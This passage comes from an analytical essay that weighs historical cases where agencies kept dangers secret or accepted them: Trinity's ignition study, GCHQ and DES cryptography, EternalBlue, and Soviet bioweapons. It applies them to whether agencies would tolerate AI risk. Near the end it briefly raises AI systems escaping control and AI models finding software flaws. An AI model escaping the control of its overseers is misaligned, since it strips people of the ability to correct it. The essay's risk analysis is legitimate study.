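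The three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react as readily as their size allows. The safety factor still stayed above 1, although it fell to about 1.6 at roughly 116 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, whereas the plutonium in the 1945 test bomb was about the size of an orange. But they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and rested on few experiments.

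The often-repeated claim that the scientists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Buck, three in a million was the most he would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe rejected both figures, saying that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probability, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

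If Compton remembered correctly, the scientists knowingly accepted a tiny risk of ending all life, which would be tolerance. If Bethe was right, they studied a danger and found that it didn't exist. LA-602 supports Bethe, since it contains no probability. But a calculation can be wrong. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake in the physics, and a 1 percent chance of ignition given such a mistake (both figures are invented), the overall risk would be 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. A mistake of this kind happened in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in its fuel.

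Teller seems to have recognised some of this. In October 1945 he told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because the scientists were then extrapolating further from known facts. He had a motive to say so, since he was arguing that the much larger hydrogen bomb would be safe. In 1979, two scientists at an American weapons laboratory calculated that no explosion could ignite the air or the oceans as they are.

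In this case, a security body studied a catastrophic risk, and the government encouraged the technology because it feared that a rival, Germany, would get there first. The scientists knew more than the public for only a short time. Bethe (1946) wrote about the danger in a magazine eight months after the test, by which time there had already been "much public discussion". The study reduced the scientists' uncertainty but didn't lead them to change the bomb. There seems to be no record that anyone asked the president whether to accept the remaining doubt.

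Compton's limit was also much stricter than some security professionals would set today. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 12 percent of respondents said they would accept a risk at least 60,000 times higher than Compton's, though of a lesser catastrophe, in return for leading in AI.

### Secret leads in cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys was a serious burden for armed forces. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis describes how he found a way to avoid this at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He had read a wartime report on a way to secure telephone calls, in which the recipient adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper hears only the noise. He realised that two people might not need a shared secret if the recipient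 took part in the encryption, and in January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and openly sends their product, N. The sender turns a message M into a coded number C:

C = M^N mod N

This means raising M to the power N and keeping the remainder after dividing by N. Recovering M is easy for someone who knows P and Q and extremely hard for anyone else, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find the factors of a very large N. If P is 5 and Q is 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18.

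The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same general idea in 1976, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described almost the same method as Cocks's in April 1977. The idea now underlies most security on the internet, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that GCHQ said nothing until December 1997.

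At first outsiders had little more than GCHQ's word that it had invented public key cryptography first, and an agency gains prestige by claiming a famous invention. But Diffie accepted the claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and GCHQ later released two of Ellis's papers from 1970 (The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*). The case is therefore good evidence that an agency can know more than the public for years. GCHQ's lead was fairly short, though, since academics had a working method within three and a half years of Cocks. The case also didn't involve knowing of a danger, so it isn't evidence about whether governments tolerate dangers they know of.

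IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, in the mid-1970s, and the NSA tested it. In 1977 it became the US government's standard for protecting unclassified data, and banks used it too. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, revealed that IBM had known by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers.

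An attacker who uses the method encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Inside the cipher, each message a or b is combined with the secret key k by an operation, ⊕, that cancels itself out:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two results without knowing the key, and can look for differences that the next step produces unusually often. In one example, 8 of 32 possible pairs give the same output difference, where an even spread would give 2. The attacker can eventually use these patterns to work out parts of the key.

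IBM's team couldn't remove such patterns, but it made sure none had more than a one in four chance of getting through any single step. The chance of a pattern surviving ten steps is less than one in a million. An attack on the finished cipher needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, so it is hardly practical. IBM had known of the method for about 16 years when academics published it in 1990.

IBM kept quiet after talks with the NSA, because publishing its design rules for DES would have revealed differential cryptanalysis and taken away an advantage the United States had over other countries. Coppersmith had an interest in defending DES, which he helped design, but mathematicians can check the cipher against the rules he published, and some had already worked out several of them. The NSA and IBM therefore made DES safer against the attack but left users of weaker ciphers exposed. Designers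 elsewhere couldn't protect their ciphers against an attack they had never heard of. FEAL, from the Japanese company NTT, was one of the first ciphers that academics broke with it.

The NSA also influenced how strong DES was. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with part of the design. The committee's staff concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the cipher and that IBM had made the decisions itself. Most of the scientists the staff consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years.

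But critics were right to worry about the key. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every possible key within a day. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

DES is the best precedent among these cases for the claim that agencies secretly steer development. The NSA persuaded a private company to change a product that millions of people would depend on, and asked the company not to discuss some of what it had learned. But the steering strengthened the cipher in some ways and weakened it in others, leaving it unusually strong against a secret attack and fairly weak against an obvious one. The steering also wasn't very secret, since outsiders suspected the NSA's involvement from the start and Congress investigated within a year of the cipher's adoption.

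### The flaw the NSA kept

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post article from May 2017, reports that the agency used it for more than five years. Former employees said that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept the tool because it was extremely useful. One former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal", and another compared using it to fishing with dynamite.

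The staff also knew what could go wrong. One of them said that if a target discovered the tool and turned it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable". In the early years, NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. That rule existed mainly because the tool often crashed the computers it attacked, and it did little to reduce the risk of theft.

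In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017, but it did not warn the public, according to International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* The Shadow Brokers released one of the tools, EternalBlue, in April. On 12 May criminals used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the interior ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil. Many of the victims had not installed Microsoft's fix.

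This case comes closest to tolerance. NSA officials recognised the danger and could have reduced it by telling Microsoft about the flaw, but for years they chose not to. The account of their discussions comes from anonymous former employees, and the NSA didn't comment. But the leaked tool and Microsoft's repair confirm that the agency had kept a serious flaw secret.

Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". His reasoning resembles the race argument, because other countries would go on using the flaws they found. This is a reasonable objection to disclosing every flaw, but a weaker one to disclosing a flaw that exposed the whole Defense Department. The people who bore the risk, such as patients in British hospitals, had no say and got no obvious benefit.

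The government already had a process for deciding which flaws to disclose. The NSA had long made these decisions internally, but in 2014 President Barack Obama's National Security Council brought in other agencies. Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, notes that outsiders didn't know whether every flaw went through the process or whether officials later reviewed the ones they kept secret. Six months after WannaCry, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) set out a public version of the rules, which favour disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using a flaw.

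The government disclosed 39 software flaws in fiscal 2023, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It had first considered ten of them in earlier years and presumably decided to keep them secret. It doesn't know how many of the 39 the software makers repaired, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The public figures also leave out how many flaws the government kept secret. Some flaws never enter the government's review process, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

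Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said that the government reports about 90 percent of the flaws it finds. If that was still true in 2023, it kept about four flaws secret that year. That would be a good reporting rate but a poor guide to the damage, because an agency has the most reason to keep the flaws that give access to the most computers.

### The weapons programme that the West missed

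In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons. Within two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation and worked on diseases such as plague, anthrax and Ebola. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary of an institute director who defected to Britain in October 1989, reports that the network employed several thousand scientists and technicians. Pasechnik was the first person to tell Western intelligence how large the programme was.

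Western agencies had received a warning ten years earlier, in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. That year a senior British official still described the threat from biological weapons as nebulous. Western governments were preoccupied with nuclear missiles. The United States had also given up its own biological weapons in 1969, which led many people to think they didn't work very well.

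The agencies had some idea of the danger. The CIA warned, in an assessment that has since been declassified, that the Soviet Union might be able to make biological weapons within months of starting production, and that it could have tested prototypes as early as 1981. But these were cautious judgements about possible research and small tests, while the actual programme was industrial in scale. The programme's historians learned much more from former Soviet scientists than from declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. An unknown number of American intelligence reports remain secret, so the agencies may have understood more than the public record shows.

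For Western agencies, the case doesn't illustrate any of the five claims very well. It supports the rival explanation that an agency has not noticed a danger, or has noticed part of it and doubted the rest. The agencies didn't study the danger adequately or do much to reduce it, but they can't have accepted a risk whose size they didn't know.

The Soviet government's own conduct fits the suspicion about AI much better, and shows that a state can do everything the suspicion describes. Soviet officials knew the danger, since their laboratories existed to make diseases more deadly. They funded the work for security reasons, directed it secretly through a supposedly civilian body, and continued after the accident at Sverdlovsk. In the programme's final years, Soviet leaders discussed how to hide it from the United States and Britain, according to the National Security Archive's *Cracking open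 the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

The Soviet leaders also seem to have been racing against a programme that no longer existed, because they didn't believe that the United States had given up its biological weapons. American intelligence may have encouraged this error. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a hidden biological weapons programme, which historians quoted by the Federation of American Scientists call "a horrendous mistake". In the terms of the race argument, Soviet leaders put q, the chance that the rival would go ahead anyway, far too high, and secrecy and deception can in this way keep a race going even if one side has stopped.

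The programme stayed hidden for about 15 years. This is not surprising, because by David Robert Grimes's formula for how long secrets last, a secret known to 5,000 people has roughly a one in four chance of being exposed in that time. A germ laboratory is also easier to disguise than a large AI data centre, because it can look like a vaccine factory.

### How well the cases fit AI

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened or because the secret was remarkable, so they are a poor guide to how often agencies accept dangers. Suppose agencies learn of 100 serious dangers, reduce 90 and accept ten. Five of the accepted dangers lead to famous disasters, while historians write about only two of the 90 that agencies reduced. A reader who found these seven cases might conclude that agencies accept about 70 percent of the dangers they learn of, when in this example they accept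 10 percent.

Governments have also acted to reduce known dangers, though these cases are less memorable. The US government disclosed 39 security flaws in 2023, and it gave up biological weapons in 1969, although that was easier to do while keeping nuclear ones. Cases in which agencies accepted a danger and no disaster followed can also be undercounted, because they may still be secret.

Secrets of this kind have taken between about four and 27 years to come out.

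| What insiders knew | Known inside by | Outsiders learned | How they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb might ignite the air | 1942 | By early 1946 | Public debate and Bethe's article |
| Public-key encryption | 1970 | 1997 | GCHQ published Ellis's account |
| IBM's and the NSA's knowledge of differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1994 | An IBM designer wrote about it |
| The flaw behind EternalBlue | About 2012 | 2017 | Theft and leaks |
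| The scale of Soviet biological weapons work | 1974 | 1989 | A scientist defected |

An agency that reached an alarming conclusion about frontier models in 2024 could easily keep it secret until the 2030s. The lack of any such disclosure so far is therefore only weak evidence that agencies know nothing alarming.

These cases differ from AI mainly in who employs the experts. The Manhattan Project hired many of the world's best nuclear physicists. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the US National Science Foundation in the 1970s regarded the NSA as the only place in government with competent cryptographers, and few people outside government worked on ciphers. Ellis explains that most scientists want to be the first to publish, but cryptographers traditionally worked in closed communities because their work loses value if an adversary learns of it. A state can get ahead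 and stay ahead when it employs the leading experts and they keep their work secret.

Private companies build frontier models and employ most of the people who understand them best. They now also compete with agencies at finding software flaws, which was once an agency speciality. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that Anthropic's Mythos had allegedly found thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing. Models that anyone can download may be nearly as good at this. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says that a researcher has already used one, the Chinese model Kimi K3, to find previously unknown flaws. If the NSA kept a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited secret today, someone else might well find it with a model within months, so secrecy would bring less benefit and more risk.

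DES is the closest parallel to the current arrangement, because a private company had the dangerous knowledge and an agency asked it to keep quiet. Something similar could happen with AI if the government's classified tests revealed a serious fault in a commercial model. But an agency would find it much harder to keep AI companies quiet for 16 years. IBM was one company with a small team of cryptographers, while several AI companies in at least two countries are working on similar models, and their researchers often change employers.

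The dangers also differ. The physicists of 1946 could set an upper limit on the energy from nitrogen because the forces involved were well understood. Nobody has a comparable calculation for loss of control of AI, so officials can't claim to be as confident as Bethe was. The obvious remedy for EternalBlue was to tell Microsoft. Officials who worry about AI systems escaping control have several possible precautions but don't know of a fix that would work, so it is harder to prove that they are tolerating the risk rather than unsure what to do.

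Past cases should affect the prior odds on tolerance. EternalBlue shows that a modern Western agency can recognise a serious danger to the public, discuss a precaution within its power and decide against it. An agency might do the same with AI. If someone raises the probability of tolerance from 20 to 30 percent for this reason (again, the figures are invented), the leaked paper in the earlier example, with its likelihood ratio of 1.33, would then raise it to about 36 percent instead of 25.

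These cases also can't show that any agency would accept a risk of human extinction. NSA officials accepted a danger they could imagine recovering from. Only the physicists in these cases considered the end of life on Earth, and they kept calculating until nearly all of them thought it impossible.
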